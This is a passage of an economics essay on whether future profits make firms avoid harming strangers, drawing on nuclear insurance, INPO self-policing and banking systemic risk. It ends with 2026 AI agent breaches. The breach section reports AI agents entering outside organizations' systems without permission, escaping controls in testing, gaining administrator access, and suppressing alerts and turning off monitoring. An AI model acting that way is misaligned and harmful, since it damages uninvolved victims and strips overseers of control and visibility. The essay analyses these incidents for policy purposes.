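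The cost of insurance also complicates the case for holding developers strictly liable. Many legal scholars favor strict liability because carelessness is hard to prove when nobody can explain an AI system's decision. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that they overlook the cost of insuring that liability. Suppose an AI error leaves a patient needing $50,000 of treatment, which her health insurance already covers. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer has to cover the same injury, and the developer raises its prices to pay the premium. Patients then pay twice to insure against the same loss. In Geistfeld's view, strict liability could make AI safer and still leave patients worse off, if the added safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs.

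This objection is serious for common injuries to people who use a product, but weaker for the harms that franchise value fails to prevent. Strangers don't buy the product, so they don't pay its higher price. In a catastrophe, the victims' own insurance may exclude the loss or run out, in which case there is little cover to duplicate.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

American nuclear power shows what happens when private insurers, an industry and a government divide up a potentially enormous loss in advance. In the 1950s, electric utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plants to carry liability cover and limits what they can owe. The current figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which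 the agency published in July 2025:

| Layer of cover | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Payments by the whole industry | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | The same owners, about $7.9 million for each reactor | About $0.75 billion |
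| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress provides it | No fixed amount |

The law sets the first layer for large reactors at "the maximum amount of liability insurance available from private sources" (OpenJurist). Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the bill is divided equally among all large reactors, so the company that had the accident pays no more per reactor than its competitors.

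If an accident did $100 billion of harm to the public, insurers and reactor owners would pay a little over $16 billion. The other $84 billion or so would fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if Congress stepped in, though the law commits Congress only to consider whether more relief is needed. A company that owned just the one reactor would pay about $166 million, less than 0.2 percent of the harm, which makes *a* about 0.0017 in the formula for the owners' stake.

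The owners would probably lose the reactor too, and that gives them a much stronger reason to be careful. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the following decades. The damaged reactor never ran again. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that an owner might be unable to clean up its site, and began to require separate insurance for cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

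Whether or not insurance has made reactors safer, insurers seem to judge the danger well. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government-commissioned report estimated one in every 20,000. Trout reports that a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers also inspect each site and charge more for worse ones, and their ratings tend to agree with those of the regulator and the industry's safety body.

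But the premiums are small. An average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, so even doubling the premium for a badly run plant would be a trivial penalty next to the plant's value. The threat of sharing a competitor's bill didn't achieve much by itself either. Congress added the industry-wide layer in 1975, but plant owners set up a serious system for policing one another only after Three Mile Island. It is also hard to separate the insurers' influence from that of federal inspectors, who can shut a plant down.

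The limit on liability had a clearer effect on how many reactors companies built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear power, as Congress intended. The government raised the activity level by agreeing that owners wouldn't have to pay for the worst accidents. Whether the country gained depends on what the electricity was worth and how likely those accidents were.

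CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses that are too large and too correlated for private insurers. A backstop would compensate victims. But under the nuclear version, the company responsible for an accident pays a very small share of the cost, and a frontier developer might not lose anything as valuable as a reactor in an accident.

### If the government would not let the firm fail

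A government can also carry a loss it never promised to cover. After a disaster, it will find it hard to refuse help to the victims, or to let a company close if the country depends on it. Owners who expect this have less reason to prevent the disaster, a problem economists call charity hazard.

A rescue weakens the owners' incentives less if it keeps the firm running without protecting its shareholders. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan's government put a trillion yen into the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, and took control of it. The Tokyo region kept its electricity supplier, but the old shareholders lost most of their money. If the owners of the $500 billion firm in the worked example expected to lose nine-tenths of its value in a similar rescue, they would still have $450 billion at stake and would leave a 0.44 percent risk instead of 0.4 percent.

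Suppose the government might lend the firm money on easy terms after an accident and leave the owners' shares intact. If the owners thought this as likely as losing everything, their expected loss from an accident would be $250 billion, and they would leave twice as much risk in place. The franchise would be as valuable as before, but it would have an even chance of surviving an accident.

Trout also mentions less obvious forms of help, such as emergency services, relief for victims, and favorable loans or contracts. A government makes *a* smaller if it pays to contain an outbreak and never bills the developer, and makes *b* smaller if it keeps buying from the developer after other customers have left. Trout looked briefly at BP's 2010 oil spill and found that the company got little such help, though it relied on the government's emergency response before paying for it.

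Trout thinks a government rescue of a frontier AI developer is becoming more likely, because American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated the industry as vital to the economy and national security. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's data centers. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want such guarantees. The discussion was about paying for construction, not about accidents, but it showed that people in the industry could imagine government support.

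David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, and others would take the place of one that failed. Politicians often rule out bailouts before a crisis and change their minds during it, but his reason is a good one. A government agency that loses one AI model can usually switch to another, whereas Tokyo had no second electricity company ready to take over. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it was already relying on more than one developer. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue was close to OpenAI's, which also suggests that customers have a real alternative.

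A government that needed a particular model could keep it running without saving the owners. It could take the company over, as Japan did, or arrange for a competitor to buy the model and hire the staff. This would be harder if the best researchers left, and they might leave if their own shares had become worthless, so the government would have a reason to treat shareholders generously. A developer could also have a lot of bargaining power if only its engineers knew how to stop the accident.

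Public anger makes a rescue less likely. Trout notes that the more one expects a disaster to bring a harsh regulatory response, the less one should expect a bailout. The two can coexist, because a government can keep a service going while punishing its owners. But voters would probably object to protecting the shareholders of a company whose model had just helped kill thousands of people.

In 2026, the government seems unlikely to rescue the owners of a single American developer, but quite likely to give some help with the cleanup. The owners would therefore probably lose almost as much in a ruinous accident as they would without the government. This could change if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, or if agencies built a developer's models so deeply into military or tax systems that replacing them would take years.

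The prospect of a government rescue weakens the argument that monopoly profits would make a developer careful. A monopoly makes the franchise more valuable, but it also leaves the government with no other developer to rely on. Suppose a developer's owners would lose $500 billion in a ruinous accident, with no hope of rescue. A monopoly then doubles the company's value but creates a 50% chance that the government would save it with their shares intact. Their expected loss from an accident is still $500 billion, so they take no more care than before.

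## Separate the firm's own risk from the risk it shares with rivals

The formula for the owners' stake assumes that only the firm's own accidents can destroy its profits. But a competitor's accident may scare customers away from the whole industry, and a competitor with a better product may take the firm's customers. If AI can cause a large enough catastrophe, an accident at any developer could also kill the owners of all the others. In each case, a valuable franchise leads the firm to take a different amount of care than the formula suggests.

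### When one firm's accident hurts the whole industry

A careful firm can lose business because of a careless competitor, which doesn't have to make up the loss. Trout points out that customers often know an industry's reputation better than they know the safety of any one firm's product. If a bakery burns down, the one next door gains its customers, but if it poisons them, people might stop buying bread from either shop.

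Suppose five AI developers each have $400 billion of franchise value, and a serious accident at any one of them would destroy half of every developer's franchise value. The industry would lose $1,000 billion, but the firm that had the accident would lose only $200 billion. If that firm loses nothing else, it leaves a 1 percent risk under the worked example's assumptions. It would leave 0.2 percent if it also had to count its competitors' losses, though neither figure includes the harm to people outside the industry.

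This is a point in favor of monopoly. One company that owned all five franchises would lose the whole $1,000 billion, so it would take more care with each project (though a government might also be more likely to rescue it). But separate firms can get some of the same benefit if they find a way to make one another careful, as American nuclear power companies tried to do after the Three Mile Island accident.

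Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States had 70 commercial reactors, which had run for a combined 400 years or more without a major accident affecting the public. In 2010 testimony reproduced in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), the head of the industry's safety institute said that the accident killed and injured nobody, but that utilities then canceled nearly 100 plants that were planned or under construction. Some of those would probably have been canceled anyway, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Even so, companies that had nothing to do with the accident bore a large part of its cost.

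The damage can also cross borders. Trout notes that nuclear accidents in Ukraine and Japan helped anti-nuclear movements succeed in Germany and Switzerland. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong.

### How nuclear companies policed one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people about how the American industry responded. The title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the plant owners' position, since the worst-run plant in the country could ruin them all. Within months of the accident, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and chose as its head a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

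Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since it began. By 2010 the institute had about 400 staff and an annual budget of $99 million, most of it from members' dues. It had carried out nearly 1,200 inspections, or roughly one at each plant every two years. Its inspectors look at the managers as well as the machinery. Some are engineers on loan from other companies, who take what they learn back to their own plants.

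During the first five years, some companies did little about the problems INPO's inspections found, so it began to give each plant a numerical rating. It now discusses the ratings at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. Stoneturn Consultants, who draw on Rees's research, call this "management by embarrassment". A poor rating also costs money. The mutual insurer that the plant owners set up after the accident requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

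INPO can't legally close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and this made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore. Rees says INPO got the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania replaced. According to Trout, INPO did this by passing damaging information to the commission, and the plant's owner lost its chief executive and chief operating officer. INPO also persuaded several other operators to shut down a reactor or delay restarting it until they had fixed a safety problem.

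The threat of stricter rules also helped keep the companies committed. Rees found that they had created INPO partly to avoid tighter regulation, and Trout cites later work arguing that the arrangement lasts only while that threat remains. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that oil companies set up something similar, but its report, quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, called self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight".

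American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91 percent and had none, and its workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of the earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive. Federal inspectors were also active throughout the period, so INPO can't take all the credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants.

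The companies also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether INPO would have persuaded them to spend money on reducing a danger that never interrupted production. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent a near-disaster in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Reviews by the regulator, Congress's auditors and the operator all concluded that the plant and the regulator could have avoided it by following their own procedures.

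A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide one another's failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. In the mid-1980s, a group of industry leaders recommended that INPO publicly name the best and worst plants. The industry accepted all of the group's recommendations except that one. INPO says confidentiality makes plant staff more candid, which may well be true, but it also means people may never find out that they live near a badly run plant.

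Trout expects AI developers to face the same problem. He sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, but thought in 2025 that it had a very long way to go. There are only a handful of frontier developers, which should make agreement easier. However, most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning how to take its customers. AI developers would have to let direct competitors inspect them. They would also have to comply with antitrust law, and because they don't need a license, no American agency could revoke one if a developer refused to cooperate.

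A developer could still benefit from giving its safety methods away. If a competitor's accident would cost the developer $200 billion, the developer gains from anything that makes the accident less likely. This incentive partly offsets the tendency Trout describes for firms to invest too little in basic safety research when others can copy the results. The incentive is weaker if the method also improves the competitor's product.

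### When a rival may take the profits anyway

Now suppose there is some chance that a competitor will wipe out the firm's value whatever the firm does. Call this chance *q*. If it happens, the owners have nothing left to lose in an accident of their own. They still have their full stake, S, only in the remaining cases, so their expected stake is

(1 − q)S

If *q* is 50 percent, a $500 billion stake counts as $250 billion when the owners decide how much to spend on care. In the worked example, the risk they leave in place doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a firm with an even chance of failing because of poor sales, but here even a well-run firm can have less reason to be careful.

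The fall is smaller if the competitor takes only the franchise. Suppose $100 billion of the $500 billion is in other assets the owners would keep. An accident would then cost them $500 billion half the time and $100 billion the other half, an average of $300 billion, so they would leave a risk of about 0.67 percent in place.

*q* depends mostly on what competitors might do. If the only danger is an accident elsewhere, *q* is small when accidents are rare. If five developers each leave a 0.4 percent risk of an accident, each faces about a 1.6 percent chance of an accident at one of the other four. Even if such an accident would ruin everybody, that chance lowers the expected value of a $500 billion stake only to $492 billion. For *q* to reach 50 percent from accidents alone, the owners would have to believe that their competitors were extremely dangerous. But a founder could easily believe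 there was an even chance that a competitor would build a much better model and take the market, and this would weaken the incentive just as much.

A share price already reflects this danger, so anyone who uses it to estimate the stake has to avoid subtracting the danger again. A company that would be worth $1,000 billion if it stayed ahead, and nothing if it fell behind, might trade at $500 billion because investors think the chances are even. Its owners' expected stake is then $500 billion, and halving the share price would wrongly give $250 billion. The formula should start from what the company would be worth if no competitor ruined it, which is $1,000 billion here.

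The problem is worse if taking care makes the firm more likely to fall behind. Suppose the firm with $400 billion of franchise value and $100 billion of other assets is about to release a model with a 0.8 percent risk of a ruinous accident. Another month of testing would reduce the risk to 0.6 percent but add one percentage point to the chance that a competitor takes all its customers. On average, the delay would save the owners $1 billion and cost them $4 billion, so they release the model now.

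A larger franchise wouldn't change their minds. If the firm's franchise and other assets were both worth twice as much, the testing would save the firm $2 billion and cost it $8 billion. If the accident would do $5,000 billion of harm to everybody else, a month of testing is worth $10 billion to them, and they lose little if the profits move from one company to another.

Developers sometimes reply that they have to stay ahead because their competitors are less careful. This can be a good reason to hurry, depending on the numbers. Suppose the competitor would leave a 2 percent risk where this firm would leave 0.6 percent. If the delay from testing raises the competitor's chance of winning by one percentage point, the expected harm rises by about $0.7 billion, far less than the $10 billion that the testing saves. The reply would be stronger if the delay were much more likely to change who won.

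Trout describes a 2017 model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms take even less care than Shavell's model predicts if they are more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in that position because their investors expect very fast growth.

He cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after a release. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence fits his explanation, but a company can close a team for many reasons, and researchers in most fields probably think that some kinds of work deserve more money.

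### When the accident would kill the owners too

Some researchers worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. The owners of the responsible company would die too, so the harm wouldn't fall only on other people. They might seem to have the strongest possible reason to be careful.

But the owners would lose only their own lives, while the harm includes everyone's. Suppose 1,000 people own and run the firm with $500 billion to lose, and each values their life at $10 million. Their lives add $10 billion to the stake, which reduces the remaining risk in the worked example from 0.4 to about 0.39 percent. At the same value per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, more than 150,000 times the owners' total stake.

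Someone with a fortune to enjoy may value their life at much more than $10 million. If each of the 1,000 people valued their life at $1 billion, the stake would triple and the remaining risk would fall to about 0.13 percent. The fear of dying could therefore make the firm much more careful, but still leave far more risk than anyone outside it should accept.

That fear also depends little on franchise value. A founder wants to stay alive whether her company is worth $5 billion or $500 billion. But the reward for winning the race is a hundred times larger in the second case, so higher profits may strengthen her reason to take the risk much more than her reason to avoid it.

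A better reason for optimism is that founders and staff care about other people. Even slight concern for each stranger could far outweigh their fear for themselves. Someone who valued a stranger's life at a millionth of her own would value eight billion strangers' lives at 8,000 times her own. Many people who work on AI safety say this kind of concern is why they do it, and some have left well-paid jobs because of it.

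But caring about the harm doesn't help much if the owners underestimate its likelihood. Suppose the risk without any care is 2 percent, but they believe it is 0.2 percent. In the worked example, with $500 billion at stake, they would spend nothing on care, and the risk would stay at 2 percent. Trout argues that such mistakes are likely because founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic and fond of risk, and because the developer most willing to race ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

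Good intentions can fail even when each developer judges the risk fairly well. Suppose five developers all want what is best for the world, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 23 percent. With ten developers it is 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because one mistaken developer can act alone and the others can't undo it.

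The unilateralist's curse is a reason to want few developers, or to require that they agree before anyone releases a dangerous system. The calculation would be the same if they were all charities, so it gives no reason to want them to be profitable.

A founder who cares about strangers may also conclude that slowing down is pointless because somebody else will build the system anyway. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a competitor will kill everyone whatever she does, her own caution can save lives only half the time. This halves the effect of both her concern for others and the owners' concern for their money.

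### Why banks might choose to fail together

Banks provide the best evidence on how franchise value affects risks that firms share. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure, or several at once, damages a whole industry or economy. The early studies by Keeley and by Demsetz and her coauthors couldn't show whether franchise value reduced systemic risk, because they measured how risky each bank was on its own.

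Acharya (2009), in *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation*, models banks that choose how similar their investments are. When one bank fails, it harms the others, and limited liability means owners don't bear the wider damage if all the banks fail. These two effects give banks a reason to make similar investments, so that they survive or fail together.

For example, suppose two banks can each lend either to property developers or to farmers. Each kind of lending has a 10 percent chance, independent of the other, of going so badly that it bankrupts every bank that chose it. A bank that survives is worth $100 million to its owners if the other survives too. If the other fails, nervous depositors demand higher interest, and the survivor is worth only $60 million.

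| | Banks lend to different groups | Banks lend to the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 10% |
| Average value to each bank's owners | $86.4 million | $90 million |

The owners are better off if both banks lend to the same group, because their bank never has to operate in the aftermath of the other's failure, but this harms everyone else because the banks are ten times as likely to fail together. A regulator who examined either bank by itself would see no change.

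A larger franchise makes this problem worse by increasing the owners' gain from lending to the same group. If every value in the example were ten times as large, that gain would be $36 million instead of $3.6 million. The owners would prefer the banks to lend to different groups if the surviving bank picked up enough of the failed bank's customers, for example if this made the survivor worth $140 million instead of $60 million.

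In Acharya's model, rules based only on a bank's own risk, as capital requirements usually are, don't solve the problem and can make it worse. He concludes that regulators should also look at how likely a bank is to fail at the same time as others. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* describes how caution at each bank can endanger all of them. A bank that sells a risky asset when investors become nervous is being prudent, but if many banks sell at once, the price collapses and they all lose money.

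The prospect of a government rescue gives banks another reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a government that would let one bank close may feel obliged to help when many fail together. Economists call this "too many to fail". Morrison and Walther, in *Market Discipline and Systemic Risk*, accept that rescues distort banks' choices but doubt that government policy fully explains why banks take the same risks.

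### What happened before and after the financial crisis

*Charter value, risk-taking and systemic risk in banking* (2020) tests whether franchise value restrained systemic risk around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It covers 853 banks, excluding small community banks, in 28 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Bakkar, Rugemintwari and Tarazi measured each bank's own risk, and also used share prices to estimate how badly it would suffer in a general market fall and how much its distress would add to the danger to the financial system.

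Before the crisis, among the largest banks, those with more franchise value took more risk and also posed more systemic risk. The same was true among large American and European banks. The pattern was strongest among very large banks and among large banks that were growing fast. During and after the crisis, higher franchise value went with less risk of both kinds.

One explanation is that investors before 2007 were paying for profits that came from risky growth. Bakkar and his coauthors cite earlier research that attributes the rise in American banks' franchise value partly to a stock-market boom that may have been irrational. A high share price could be a sign that a bank was taking a lot of risk rather than a reason for it to take less. The largest banks may also have been valuable partly because investors expected governments to save them.

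The reversal isn't clear evidence that franchise value had begun to restrain risk. During a crisis, investors mark down the shares of the banks in most trouble, so those banks will have low franchise value and high risk whatever caused the trouble. The researchers tried to correct for the effect of risk on share prices, but a full correction is hard when franchise value and risk are both measured from those prices.

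In *Foreseen Risks*, Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter (2019) offer a theory in which franchise value restrains risk but rises and falls with the business cycle. When it falls, banks become more willing to make risky loans. Since a downturn reduces many banks' profits at once, they could lose their reason for caution at the same time. This would endanger the banking system even if every bank behaved as Marcus and Keeley predicted.

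In the 2020 study, franchise value before the crisis seems to have restrained neither the largest banks' risk of their own failure nor their risk to the system, though their failure would have done the most harm to others. A regulator who relied on those banks' high share prices in 2006 would therefore have been wrongly reassured. After the crisis, franchise value may have restrained both risks. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that franchise value protected banks from their own failure but left the system exposed.

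## Apply the test to the AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission. Investors had valued each company at close to a trillion dollars that spring, so the owners had a lot of franchise value to protect. Most of the victims had no dealings with the companies, so the breaches are a small test of whether future profits keep a company from harming strangers.

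### Who suffered, and how badly

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News, the agents reached five customer datasets but didn't affect Hugging Face's other models, applications or software packages. The company presumably spent a lot of staff time investigating the attack and repairing its systems.

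A month earlier, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data had entered three Australian government websites. It reached some private files, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes them as general data about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor.

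The slow warning was arguably worse than the breach. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's reporting, OpenAI discovered the breach in August and emailed a government agency's general address on September 10. The message took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity center. If the files had held medical records, patients would have gone about three months without knowing.

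Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that software from one of the tests had run on 15 systems.

There may be other victims. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and SGGP reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. In some of them, the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems rather than attacking outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. It would be harder to judge Google and Meta by their sales, because both earn most of their money from advertising and losing some AI clients would barely change the total.

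### What the breaches cost the companies

By early December, no court or regulator appears to have made either company pay a fine or compensation for these breaches. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). The agent turned out to have broken no current Australian law, and the police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The share of the harm that the firm must pay, *a* in the formula for the owners' stake, was apparently zero in this case.

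California's lawsuit may cost OpenAI more. On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, or a danger to the community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

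If the court counted 80 violations by the two OpenAI entities that the lawsuit names, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of the company's revenue. If it counted a million misled users instead, the penalties would total $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than either, because it might delay new products. The court hasn't yet ruled on any of this.

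In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The cost of that protection is an externality that falls on every organization that strengthens its defenses because of the breaches, even if no agent ever attacks it. Ordinary damages claims would not recover most of this cost.

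OpenAI faces other legal trouble over the Hugging Face attack. In September, a group called LASST asked a court to stop the company's agents from hacking anyone again, and OpenAI said the case had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Responding to these demands takes up lawyers' and managers' time.

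The consequences for Anthropic seem to have been milder, and California sued only OpenAI. But Anthropic had to explain itself to investors because it was about to go public. Its prospectus cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The prospectus also warned that people might sue the company over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

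Even full compensation would have been a small expense for OpenAI. Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face and its customers a made-up $50 million, and OpenAI had to pay all of it. The payment would equal less than nine hours of OpenAI's revenue, or 0.004 percent of what investors think the company is worth.

New rules could be the largest cost. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including safety standards, compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose large penalties. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. But these rules would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. If OpenAI and four competitors each paid the same amount to comply, OpenAI would bear only a fifth of the total cost, even though its agent prompted the rules.

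### What happened to their sales and value

Both companies grew quickly in the quarter when the breaches became public, and investors now value them much more highly than in the spring:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | About $6.8 billion (April to June) | $10 billion (July to September) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion (April to June) | $17.0 billion (July to September) |
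| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) |
| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion (May) | $1.5 trillion (November) |

OpenAI's revenue figure comes from an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the April to June figure is calculated from the growth rate in that article. Anthropic's later figures come from Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report on its share sale. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so changes in each company's revenue are more informative than the gap between the companies.

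The press overstated OpenAI's run rate in late September, when it reported nearly $70 billion, up from over $40 billion in August. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. At that rate, the $20 billion liability that Trout considered would equal nearly five months of OpenAI's revenue, rather than less than four.

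OpenAI's revenue in November was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter. The Journal's sources mainly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, rather than the breaches. OpenAI also had to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion after seeking $1.4 trillion, but investors had reasons besides the breaches to be nervous, including its heavy losses and its commitments to buy about $750 billion of computing power.

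Anthropic's revenue growth fell from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, when it disclosed its breaches. This is weak evidence that customers punished it for them, because OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter despite a larger and much more public breach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown mostly to models that people disliked and a strong competing product from OpenAI.

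Customers could have left. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a scornful commentary on OpenAI's finances, describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can probably switch more easily than most, yet many moved toward OpenAI within about two months of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that they cared much more about model quality than about the attack.

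The studies of polluters would lead us to expect this, but the evidence here is weaker. Neither company's shares traded on a stock exchange in July, so nobody can measure how the price moved when the news came out. Demand for AI was also rising so fast that the loss of some clients might not have shown in sales. Even if the breaches had reduced OpenAI's third-quarter sales from $10.5 billion to the actual $10 billion, the quarter would still have looked like a success.

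There is also no good comparison group. If Pusateri is right that every major lab has the same problem, no similar company escaped it. These figures can't rule out a lasting loss of 5 percent of OpenAI's value, which would be more than $60 billion and far more than Hugging Face could plausibly claim.

### Why the companies held back some of their work

The companies did give up training time and a planned release. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some training of its newest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI paused training again in September after another agent got around its controls. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company stopped some outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved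 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

Shelving the release may have been expensive. If OpenAI's revenue in November was 20 percent below its outlook, the shortfall was about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Most of this was probably unrelated to GPT-6.1 Astra, since the Journal's sources blame its successor. But even a tenth of it would be $100 million a month, twice the invented bill for Hugging Face.

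These decisions are weaker evidence than they first seem against the claim that future profits restrain only the risks a firm bears itself. Both companies gave up time and probably money even though the victims had little power over them, but they held back only after the breaches. Before then, the prospect of losing a franchise worth hundreds of billions of dollars hadn't been enough to make them contain their tests properly.

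A more specific allegation in Bonta's complaint fits the claim well. He says OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out while training and testing new ones. Customers use the released models, whereas a model that escapes from a test mostly endangers strangers. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because testers can't find out what a model can do if it refuses to try. But that doesn't explain why, according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

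Fear of losing customers explains the shelved release quite well. A model that exceeds its instructions endangers the client who runs it, so OpenAI would have had good reason to hold the model back even if the company cared about nobody else.

That fear explains the training pauses less well, since customers don't use a model that is still in training. But OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. According to the complaint, experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Agents like these could damage OpenAI's research or expose its secrets, so pausing training to fix the problem directly protected its future profits.

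OpenAI also had no license to lose. The nearest equivalent was a binding agreement it signed with Bonta in 2025 to get his approval for its new corporate structure. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A dispute over whether OpenAI had kept the agreement could alarm the investors it needs, and so put more of its value at risk than the lawsuit's penalties would.

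The timing also fits a fear of new regulation. Bonta's office had opened an investigation by early September, and OpenAI held back its new model within days of the news about Medicare. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* counts legal liability and tighter regulation among the main dangers to investors from misbehaving agents. A company that slows down voluntarily might hope to persuade governments that they don't need to force it to, as the nuclear companies hoped when they set up INPO.

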